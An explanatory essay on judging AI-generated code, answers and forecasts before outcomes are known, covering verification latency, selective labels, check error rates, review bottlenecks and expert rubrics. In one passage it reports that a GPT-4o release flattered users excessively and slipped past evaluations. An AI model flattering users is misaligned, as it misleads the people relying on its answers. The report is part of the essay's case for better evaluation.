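# Judging AI-generated code and answers before their outcomes are known

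## What it means to judge an output before its outcome is known

People who use AI systems usually have to decide whether to accept a piece of code, an answer or a forecast before anyone can see how it turns out. Making that judgment is called evaluation. Software engineers, doctors, lenders and forecasters faced this problem long before AI systems wrote code, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. AI has increased the volume of work to check, which is one reason Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, calls evaluation the biggest bottleneck to AI adoption.

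The first of three example outputs is a small Python function, from Huyen, that should return the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Anyone can check it in a second by running it on 15 and 20. If it doesn't return 5, it is wrong.

Another is a change to a large program. It passes the project's tests, a maintainer accepts it, and it contains a defect that only an unusual input will expose. Such defects can sit for a long time. Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-sweep*, collected 4,068 real bugs from 100 public code projects and took a snapshot of each project while the bugs were still in it. At the snapshot, the lines that developers eventually repaired had already gone untouched for a median of 481 days, and the repair came another 293 days later. (The researchers chose the snapshots at which the most bugs coexisted, which favours long-lived bugs, so a typical defect probably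 surfaces sooner than this.)

The last is a forecast. Suppose that in December 2026 a model gives a 70% probability that the first official estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2027 will exceed the first estimate for the previous quarter. Nobody can score that forecast until about August 2027. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses a question of this kind about 2026, with a rule that the Office for National Statistics release of August 13 decides the answer.

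The function, the code change and the 70% forecast are *outputs*. A *check* is any procedure that gives a verdict on an output before the outcome is known, such as running the function, testing and reviewing the code change, or comparing the forecast with a prediction market. The *verdict* is the check's result, usually accept or reject. The *outcome* is what later happens in the world, such as a crash or a published growth figure.

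People can easily mistake a verdict for an outcome, especially when the tests pass. The little function returns 5 for 15 and 20, which proves that it works for that pair, but it might still fail on zero or on negative numbers. The forecast is harder to judge, because even the outcome doesn't fully settle whether it was a good one. If growth fails to rise, the 70% may still have been sensible, since events with a true probability of 70% fail to happen three times in ten. Evaluators therefore score many forecasts together, commonly with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not).

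People who assess the check itself compare it with a verdict they treat as correct, called the *ground truth*. This verdict is sometimes the outcome and sometimes only an expert's opinion, and the difference matters a good deal.

### When the outcome arrives

Researchers on data streams, where a model makes one prediction after another, call the wait for the true answer *verification latency*. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) defines it as the time at which the true label becomes available minus the time at which the input did, and allows it to be infinite. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, add a second ingredient, which is whether anyone ever supplies a label at all. For an item that arrives at time $k$, they write

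$$O_k(t) = \mathbb{1}[k + \Delta_k \le t]\cdot A_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the delay, and $A_k$ is 1 if a label will ever arrive and 0 if not. The evaluator can use the true answer at time $t$ only when both factors equal 1. These two factors describe four situations that need different handling.

The outcome may come *at once*, as with the function, where the delay is close to zero.

The outcome may come *late*. A bank confirms a fraudulent payment weeks afterwards, and a borrower defaults months after the loan. Prati and de Faria point out that if the delay is unrelated to both the model and the answer, statistics on the cases that have come in are only out of date. Delay is a bigger problem when good and bad outcomes arrive at different speeds, as they do with code. A bug can show up on a particular day, but code is never confirmed to be free of bugs in the same way, so a change that has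 run for three months without incident may be correct or may contain a bug that nobody has found yet. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of AI-written code in public projects, describes one error that a maintainer fixed the next day and an undefined variable that lasted 42 days. Of all the issues the study tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code, some of them after more than nine months.

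How late the outcome comes also depends on how hard people look. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026), a draft written and analysed largely by AI models under Beale's direction, measured how old security bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, were when developers fixed them. The median age was 3.1 to 3.4 years in 2022–25 and 4.9 years in 2026. The draft suggests that this increase reflects more old bugs being found rather than a deterioration. As AI tools came into wide use, developers fixed code more than six months old at about three times the earlier rate, with the greatest rise for the oldest code, so the count came to include old bugs that might have stayed hidden for years longer.

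In some cases the outcome never becomes known. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether patients will recover after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of 2,497 patients, doctors limited life-sustaining treatment or another terminal event cut it short, so nobody can learn whether those patients would have woken up. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery. The researchers treated the estimates as records of expert belief rather than as ground truth, which seems right because no later fact can show that an expert was wrong. They scored the models separately on patients with known and unknown outcomes. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could still give quite different probabilities for the others.

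Finally, people may see the outcome *only if they use the output*. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a microlending company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record which of them was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the AI system would have approved, there was no repayment record. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour shows that, without further assumptions, the uncertainty about how the AI system compares with the officers grows in proportion to the share of applicants whom the officers refused but the AI system would have approved. These applicants also matter most to a lender hoping to widen access to credit. The same problem arises with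 code, because when a maintainer rejects a proposed change, no one sees whether it would have worked in production.

Selective labels remain a problem however long one waits. According to Prati and de Faria, it helps to seek the true answer for a random fraction of cases, regardless of the model's decision. This gives a smaller but representative sample.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid waiting for an outcome by backtesting. Wang and colleagues pose questions as of a past date, let the system read only what had appeared by then, and score the answers immediately. This works only if no later information reaches the system, including through the model's training. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using only questions with no known answer at the time of the forecast, but scoring then has to wait for the outcomes. When neither approach is possible, people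 often use early signals, which they can measure soon after release and hope will predict the outcome.

### What an evaluation needs

Judging an output requires context, a standard of correctness, tests, judgment, metrics, human feedback and outcome data. These fail in different ways, though some sound interchangeable.

Without context, the evaluator grades the answer to a different question. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) replayed only the last message of a conversation and got an answer that a model judged materially different in 44.7% of cases. Context about the user can also matter. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), where models predict which of two responses a user would prefer, reversing the user's profile changed accuracy by 7.26 points, while an empty placebo profile changed it by 0.1. Giving the models more time to think did not make up for a missing profile.

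If there is no standard of correctness, two reviewers can disagree without either being wrong. Huyen gives the example of a request for a good essay. No one could list every good essay, and a grade doesn't mean much until someone defines "good".

Without tests, reviewers spend their attention on faults that a computer could have caught. How much tests can check depends on the task. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) sets aside matters of taste and sorts the remaining tasks by how much work it takes to verify the output. Running code, redoing a sum or clicking on a link takes much less work than producing the output. Verifying a translation, or a number that a model has extracted from one of a million badly formatted PDFs, takes about as much work as doing the job again.

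Tests alone let through some work that a competent person would refuse. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers must accept) written by AI agents for a well-known benchmark. All of them passed the benchmark's tests, but maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after comments, so the figure doesn't measure what current agents can do.

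Metrics and human feedback should each catch faults that the other misses. In May 2025 OpenAI explained how it had released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. Offline evaluations generally looked good, as did trials with a small number of users. The only warning came from some expert testers, who remarked that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No deployment evaluation tracked flattery specifically, so OpenAI relied on the good results and released the model.

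And without outcome data, nobody finds out how often the check itself is wrong.

### How much a passed check is worth

Two numbers describe a check that returns accept or reject. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. *Specificity* is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. A wrong output that gets through is a *false acceptance*, and the false-acceptance rate is one minus the specificity. (Papers on machine learning usually say true positive rate and true negative rate.)

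A check's specificity is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, and its sensitivity is the share of correct outputs it accepts. Neither number means much alone, since a check that rejects everything has perfect specificity. Real checks can also reject many correct outputs. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, these programs rejected 79% to 96% of wrong outputs but accepted only 21% to 70% of correct ones.

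A user wants to know how likely an output is to be right, given that the check accepted it. Suppose a check accepts 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and the system is right 70% of the time. Of 1,000 outputs, 700 are right, and the check accepts 665 of them. The other 300 are wrong, and the check accepts 60 of them. So 665 of the 725 accepted outputs are right, or about 92%.

In general, let $p$ be the share of outputs that are right before any checking, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-acceptance rate. Bayes' rule gives

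$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are both right and accepted, and the denominator is the share that are accepted, right or wrong. Here is the same check applied to systems of different quality.

| System is right | Right and accepted, per 1,000 | Wrong and accepted, per 1,000 | Accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
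| 90% | 855 | 20 | 98% |
| 70% | 665 | 60 | 92% |
| 30% | 285 | 140 | 67% |
| 10% | 95 | 180 | 35% |

The check's error rates are the same in every row. A pass is weaker evidence that an output is correct on harder work because more of the outputs being checked are wrong. When 70% of outputs are correct, about one in twelve accepted outputs is wrong; when 30% are correct, it is one in three. A team that trusts a check because of its record on routine tasks will therefore be overconfident when it uses the check on difficult ones, even if the error rates hold steady.

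The check is still useful on hard work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) proposes measuring how much filtering improves on the system's unfiltered accuracy. The check adds 22 percentage points when unfiltered accuracy is 70% and 37 when it is 30%. The gain is larger on the harder work, but the result is still less trustworthy.

The arithmetic is simpler in odds. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, writes the rule as

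$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before}\times\frac{s}{f}$$

For this check the multiplier is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so odds of 7 to 3 become about 11 to 1, and odds of 3 to 7 become about 2 to 1. Lowering the false-acceptance rate can improve these odds more than raising the sensitivity. Raising the sensitivity from 95% to 100% would increase the share of the 30% system's accepted outputs that are right from 67% to only 68%. To match the better system's 92%, the false-acceptance rate would have to fall from 20% to below 4%.

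Sensitivity and specificity vary with the problem and the system being judged, although the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, now old, judge each other's answers to problems with known solutions. Sensitivity fell as the problems got harder, partly because the judging model worked out its own answer for comparison and got it wrong. Specificity fell as the system being judged got stronger. One judge caught 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, whose wrong answers came with consistent, well-organised reasoning. If we assume a sensitivity of 95% and a system that is right 70% of the time, the formula shows that accepted outputs are right 87% of the time with the first rate and 73% with the second, which is barely better than the 70% we would get with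 no check. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models false acceptance as a property of each individual case. In that model, some wrong outputs pass the check nearly every time, and an average rate hides them.

The chance that a rejection is correct also depends on how often the system is right. If the system is right 98% of the time, the check above will reject 49 correct outputs and 16 wrong ones in every 1,000, so about three-quarters of its rejections are mistaken. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, found that even fewer flags were correct, only 16.3% for the best independent tool at a realistic rate of 2% fake citations.

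Using the formula requires knowing $s$ and $f$, which a team can't work out if it sees outcomes only for the outputs it accepts. In the 70% example, such a team will eventually count 665 right and 60 wrong, and can correctly report that 92% of what it accepted was right. But it can't compute the sensitivity or the specificity, because it never learns that 35 of the rejected outputs were right and the other 240 were wrong. Both rates stay unknown until someone also establishes the ground truth for a sample of the rejected outputs.

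## Whether checking is what holds AI work back

Huyen's claim that evaluation is the biggest bottleneck to AI adoption is mainly about which applications companies build. The most common ones have an obvious measure of success. A shop can see whether recommendations increase purchases, a bank can count the money that fraud detection saves, and anyone can test code by running it. Companies may drop other ideas, some very valuable, because nobody knows how to tell whether the results are good. Huyen compares building only what is easy to evaluate to looking for a lost key under the lamppost because the light is there.

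This is a practitioner's observation, supported by examples but not by a comparison with other obstacles such as cost or poor data. It also leaves open the separate question of whether a team that already uses AI produces more than it can check. Most of the recent evidence is about that second question.

### A model of the two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the claim to the whole economy. They argue that as AI gets cheaper, growth will come to depend on how much of its output people can verify. Their simplified model lines up all tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate. The cost of having AI do task $i$ is

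$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K}$$

where $K$ is the available computing power, scaled up by accumulated knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is

$$c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t(i)}{S}$$

where $w$ is the wage, $t(i)$ is how long the truth about the task takes to emerge, and $S$ is the checker's stock of experience. Firms automate a task when $c_A$ is below the wage, and they can afford to check it when $c_H$ is below some budget $B$.

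If it currently pays to automate 30% of tasks, doubling computing power $K$ raises that to 60%. The share of tasks that people can afford to check stays the same, because the second formula doesn't include $K$. More and more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into automating them anyway.

The model depends heavily on the delay $t(i)$. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment takes years to show. The model multiplies the wage by the whole wait, even if the expert spent only an hour on the decision, because the expert remains liable for a mistake until the truth comes out. This makes $c_H$ closer to a measure of risk than of hours worked. Counting the whole wait seems fair for an auditor who signs the accounts, but less fair for a programmer who approves a change and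 moves on to the next one.

Several of the model's conclusions are assumptions. The gap widens because the formulas assume that computing power lowers one cost and not the other. The model also takes the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given. In reality, firms or their insurers might raise the budget after a few expensive failures, which would narrow the gap. Catalini and colleagues also count a check as execution rather than verification once a machine can perform it, as with a software test. Verification then consists of whatever machines can't yet check, so we should expect it to stay expensive.

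They treat AI that checks AI in a similar way. They expect the two systems to share blind spots and represent this with a penalty, which they set far above one without estimating it. They also assume that experience $S$ will shrink as AI takes over the routine work that junior staff learn from, unless firms pay for simulated practice. Both assumptions are plausible, but we can't use the model to find out whether they are true.

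### What happened at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

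Developers started using the AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare each developer's monthly output before and after starting. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. This method, which economists call a staggered difference-in-differences design, removes the effects of stable differences between developers and of anything that affected everyone in a given month. It can't rule out that people started using AI just as they decided to work differently, although the researchers looked for signs of this and found few.

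The average number of pull requests per active developer at the company more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute an increase by a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at the same time, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review (one with a written human comment) fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives approximate counts for every 100 pull requests at the start.

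| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With an automated AI review | 19 | 260 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on rose from 39 to 65, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved changes without comment about twice as often. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so comments are only a rough guide to how closely they read. Still, it is hard to believe that reviewers with twice the load read everything as closely as before.

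Checking seems to have slowed this company down for a while. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and that figure then fell. For changes with a written human review, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall delay shrank because the company sent fewer changes through careful human review, which is also why the limit imposed by checking barely shows in its output figures.

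The evidence about review is weaker than the evidence about productivity. Every developer switched to automated review at about the same time, so He and colleagues had no comparison group and report the change as a trend. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on tool budgets and many new code repositories.

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas one might expect them to rise if thinner review had let through a lot of bad code. In the week after merging a change labelled as AI-written, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. This suggests they were doing more work in general, not just more repairs.

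He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they are right not to claim more. A week or two is a short time to find a bug, and most of the bugs that Lieret and colleagues collected had been in the code for over a year. Fast growth in the number of changes also makes the revert share misleadingly low. If a team reverts 2% of its changes three months after merging them, and its volume doubles in those three months, reverts will be only 1% of its current pull requests. And a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. The count therefore leaves out faults that nobody has noticed and code that works but will be very hard to maintain.

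### Gains that shrink before they reach users

A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found that most of the extra code never turns into extra software. The researchers followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because some apparent non-users today might be using AI undetected.

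With all the tools together, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers recorded 180% more commits, the small bundles of changes that they save as they work. Pull requests rose by about 150%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%, so much of the gain disappeared between opening a pull request and releasing the software. Between those two steps, developers review the code, merge it, package it and decide whether a release is worth making. The study doesn't separate these activities, so it doesn't show how much of the loss is due to checking.

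Demirer and colleagues estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are only useful in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. To see what 0.25 means, suppose that code and human effort have equal weight at some stage and that human effort stays the same. If the amount of code rises to $x$ times its old level, the standard formula for output relative to its old level is

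$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Twice as much code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by 26%.

For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. Gamble (2026), who interviewed Codreanu about the study, writes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly half of the researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that physical experiments and validation are now the bottleneck.

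These are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, helped run the survey. The backlog is also a different problem from the software company's. More reviewers won't clear a queue of hypotheses that need laboratory time, because the outcomes come from experiments, which are slow. The same scientists also report spending substantial time verifying AI output, which is closer to code review.

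*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) shows some of that checking in over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists went back to the model for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The messages don't include checks done elsewhere, such as rerunning an analysis, so this isn't a full count of the scientists' checking.

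### Reasons to doubt the claim

Plenty of work is far easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which can take an hour to solve and a moment to check. Preparation can make checking even easier. An answer key or a thorough set of tests takes effort to write, but it can then grade any number of solutions. The average effort of checking an output therefore falls as volume grows, the opposite of what Catalini and colleagues assume.

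According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The ideal task has an agreed standard of success and a check that takes seconds, runs on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Training consists of a huge number of graded attempts, so a good check speeds it up. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes the same point in terms of how far an AI can "practice" something, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes.

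If they are right, AI will improve fastest where checking is easy. Fewer wrong outputs will reach the check, and those that pass will be more likely to be right. But a growing share of the remaining work will be hard to check, like Wei's own counterexamples. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Work whose outcome arrives late can't meet the condition that a check takes seconds, unless somebody finds a quick substitute for the outcome. Wei and Catalini and colleagues both expect AI to improve quickly on tasks that are easy to measure, but they differ on how many slow checks people can turn into fast ones.

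AI can also do much of the checking. A computer can verify a formal proof with almost no human effort, and at the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers overtook human ones within months. The number of faults the AI reviewers miss determines whether they remove the bottleneck or only hide it.

Other limits may matter more than checking, or take effect sooner. When the software company announced its target, output barely changed. Output grew as developers gained experience with the tools, and the heaviest users roughly tripled theirs while light users gained nothing (though productive people may simply use AI more). The effect on output was about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and about 12% in older ones, though the researchers couldn't distinguish the 12% from zero. Faster review wouldn't have helped much for light users or people working in old code that AI tools handle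 badly.

Lack of demand may also hold AI work back. Demirer and colleagues looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, in which case better checking might have helped, or people may be slow to discover them. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

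Checking limits some AI work, and at the software company it broke down under pressure. Nobody has shown that checking is the biggest limit in general, and the biggest limit probably varies a lot from team to team.

### Finding out whether it limits a particular team

A team can begin by estimating how much of its working time goes on checking. Suppose the answer is 40%, with the other 60% spent on writing. If AI made writing instant, each output would still take 40% of the time it used to, so the same people could produce at most 1/0.4, or 2.5 times as much. More generally, if checking takes a share $c$ of the time and AI makes writing $a$ times faster,

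$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{c + (1-c)/a}$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With $c$ at 40%, writing ten times faster gives a gain of 2.2, and writing twenty times faster gives 2.3. If a team that already writes ten times faster halved its checking time instead, the gain would rise to 3.8.

The 2.5 figure is an upper limit, and real teams will often fall short of it. If AI's outputs take 20% longer to check than human ones, the limit drops to 2.1. The formula also assumes that people who no longer need to write can check instead. If only a few specialists can check the work and they are already fully busy, faster writing won't increase the number of checked outputs unless the specialists spend less time on each one.

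After that, the team needs to track queue time, review depth and rework, ideally from before it started using AI.

He and colleagues split the life of a pull request into the time before it is open for review, the wait until a person first responds, and the time from that response to the final decision. They ignore bots when timing the first response, because bots answer within seconds and would hide the wait for a person. Looking at the slowest tenth as well as the median helps, as does separating carefully reviewed outputs from the rest. Otherwise, queue time can appear to improve just because work is bypassing the queue.

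For code, *review depth* means the shares of changes that people comment on, approve without comment, or never look at. Since comments are a rough measure, someone should occasionally review a random sample again in detail and count the problems the first review missed.

*Rework* covers rounds of revision before acceptance and repairs afterwards. Teams should count each repair against the month in which they accepted the original output, so that growth in output doesn't dilute the repair rate. Comparing repairs with new features, as He and colleagues did, helps distinguish a team that is fixing more from one that is doing more of everything.

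The three measures need to be read together.

| Queue | Depth | Rework | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | Steady | Steady | Checking |
| Steady | Falling | Steady or rising | Checking, hidden by thinner reviews |
| Growing | Steady | Rising | Poor outputs that keep coming back |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Probably something else |

At the software company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to merge, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. This suggests that the delay came more from overloaded reviewers than from bad code.

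These patterns are only suggestive, and a short trial is more convincing. The team can add checking time for a month, keep its standards the same and see whether more finished work reaches users. If accepted changes pile up before the next release, or new features go unused, the bottleneck may be in releases or in adoption.

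## Deciding what counts as correct, with experts

Extra checking time does little good if the reviewers are looking for different things. A team needs a written standard that would lead two qualified people, working separately, to the same verdict on most outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the same test for a good task. The standard doesn't have to define "good" completely, and Huyen's essay example shows that nobody can list every good output in advance.

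An online shop might use an AI system to draft replies to customers who want refunds. When two support managers judge a draft, one may look at its tone and the other at what it will cost the shop. Getting them to agree starts with deciding what makes a draft good, before either of them grades one.

### From "good" to a list of criteria

The managers first need to see the customer's message, the order record and the refund policy, and to know what will happen to the draft. A promise to refund a 40-day-old order looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the policy allows refunds only within 30 days. A clumsy sentence hardly matters if an employee reads every draft before sending it, but it matters more if drafts go straight to customers.

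*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors on whether AI answers to medical questions met particular criteria. Doctors grading the same answer disagreed in 22.5% of cases. For some of the questions, a separate group of doctors had recorded what, if anything, made them uncertain. Graders disagreed in 13% of cases both when nothing was uncertain and when the medicine itself was unsettled, but in 28% when the question was ambiguous or left out information. Doctors apparently find it harder to agree on an answer to an incomplete question than on how an answer should handle real medical uncertainty.

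Supplying missing context helps experts agree, but it won't make them unanimous, because missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), researchers added follow-up questions and answers to vague requests. Agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and in some comparisons the winning model changed. Sometimes nobody can supply the detail because the user never gave it. The standard then has to specify how a good output should handle the gap, such as by asking for the order number instead of guessing.

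Next, the managers should read real drafts, ideally before they write any criteria. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, which is enough because early changes to a system tend to have large effects. For each bad draft, the managers write down what went wrong in plain words. They group these notes under names such as "promises a refund that the policy forbids" or "ignores the customer's second question".

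If the system works through many steps, it also helps to record where it first went wrong, since later errors often follow from earlier ones. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, did this for 536 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. Three people with software-engineering backgrounds practised on examples, then separately labelled the type of failure and the earliest step that someone could usefully have corrected. All three chose the same step in 74% of runs, and at least two did in 96%. A fourth person then reviewed the evidence and made the final decision, and could overrule a majority.

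Naming the failures also helps experts know what to check. All ten experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) compared AI answers with the research papers those answers described, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct.

Each named failure then becomes a statement that a grader can mark as met or not met. A specific statement such as "The reply gives the refund as £42.50, the amount in the order record" leaves very little room for argument, unlike "The reply is accurate."

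*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach in a benchmark of 200 professional tasks, such as assessing a city's roofs for solar panels, with an average of 71 criteria per task. Each criterion specifies the expected value, tolerance or property, and nearly all include an expert's note on where the right answer comes from. Three experts graded a sample of the models' work on the more important criteria, without knowing which model had produced it. Any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time.

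Most of the judgment had already gone into the criteria, so the 99.8% figure doesn't mean that experts agree that often about engineering or medicine. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, collecting the files, solving it and writing the rubric. If that expert had put a wrong value in the rubric, all three graders would have agreed on the wrong verdict.

Precise criteria can also reject correct outputs. Anthropic describes a benchmark that marked "96.12" as wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup. On another benchmark, a model failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. A team should test its criteria on a solution that everyone accepts, and on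 a few correct outputs that look very different from it, before relying on them.

*LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends settling what counts as correct before choosing who or what will do the grading. Otherwise, evaluators may be tempted to keep only the criteria that the chosen tool can grade.

### Binary grades, rubrics, scales and comparisons

The shop will either send each draft or not, so a *binary* grade of accept or reject is the natural default. It is quick, and the team can compute sensitivity and specificity directly from it. But a reject grade alone doesn't record what was wrong with the draft. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners grade AI outputs with a thumbs up or down. Three found it hard to keep every criterion in mind at once and wanted to grade each one separately.

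A *rubric* lets them do that. It suits outputs that can fail in several unrelated ways, and it shows developers what to fix. If the team wants a single score, it can give criterion $j$ a weight $w_j$ and set $m_j$ to 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Singh and colleagues weight criteria from 1 to 5, but a weighted score can hide a fatal error. Suppose obeying the refund policy has a weight of 5, and ten smaller criteria have a weight of 2 each. A reply that breaks the policy and gets everything else right scores 20 out of 25, or 80%. Making the essential criteria compulsory and scoring only the rest is safer. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants wanted a similar system, with some criteria that an output must pass and others that it could sometimes fail.

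*Scales*, such as 1 to 5, suit qualities that come in degrees, like clarity. According to *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), about half of human evaluations in language research use Likert scales, on which people choose among a few ordered options. Each point on the scale needs a description, because otherwise graders use the same number to mean different things.

Even the same grader can score the same idea very differently at different times. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate a research idea from 0 to 10, then rate it again, typically about three weeks later. They calculate that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to give 95% confidence that their opinion had really changed. A single rating of 7 is therefore weak evidence that an idea is better than one rated 5, although averages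 over many people are much steadier.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the expert sees two outputs and says which is better. This suits comparing two versions of a system, and judging qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as good writing. For *GDPval* (2025), experts compared work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced it. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, and each comparison took over an hour on average. A comparison doesn't establish whether either output is acceptable, since the better of two refund replies may still break the policy.

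### Measuring agreement

Once the criteria are ready, at least two experts should grade the same sample without seeing each other's verdicts or knowing where the outputs came from. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), readers rated comments containing a logical fallacy 1.47 points lower than sound comments when they had no information about the author. The difference was 0.42 points when they believed a person had written the comments and 1.28 points when they believed an AI system had.

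Suppose that two experts agree on 85 of every 100 outputs, and that each accepts 80%. This sounds good, but two people who accepted 80% of outputs at random would often agree too. Both would accept 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so they would agree on 68%. *Cohen's kappa* compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for chance agreement,

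$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.53$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A common rule of thumb calls 0.53 "moderate", but there is no universal pass mark. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists public datasets with values from 0.09 to 0.94. Kappa depends on the share of outputs the experts accept. The same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if each expert accepted half of the outputs, but 0.17 if each accepted 90%. So kappas from samples of different quality aren't directly comparable.

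The counts behind the number are more useful. Here they are for 200 outputs.

| | Second expert accepts | Second expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First expert accepts | 145 | 15 |
| First expert rejects | 15 | 25 |

The first expert rejects 40 outputs, and the second rejects only 25 of those. If the team treated the first expert's verdicts as ground truth, the second expert would appear to have a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of only 63%. An automated check with the same figures might be as good as a second expert. The team can't get a reliable false-acceptance rate for any check from labels like these.

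Kappa is also uncertain in small samples. Its standard error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

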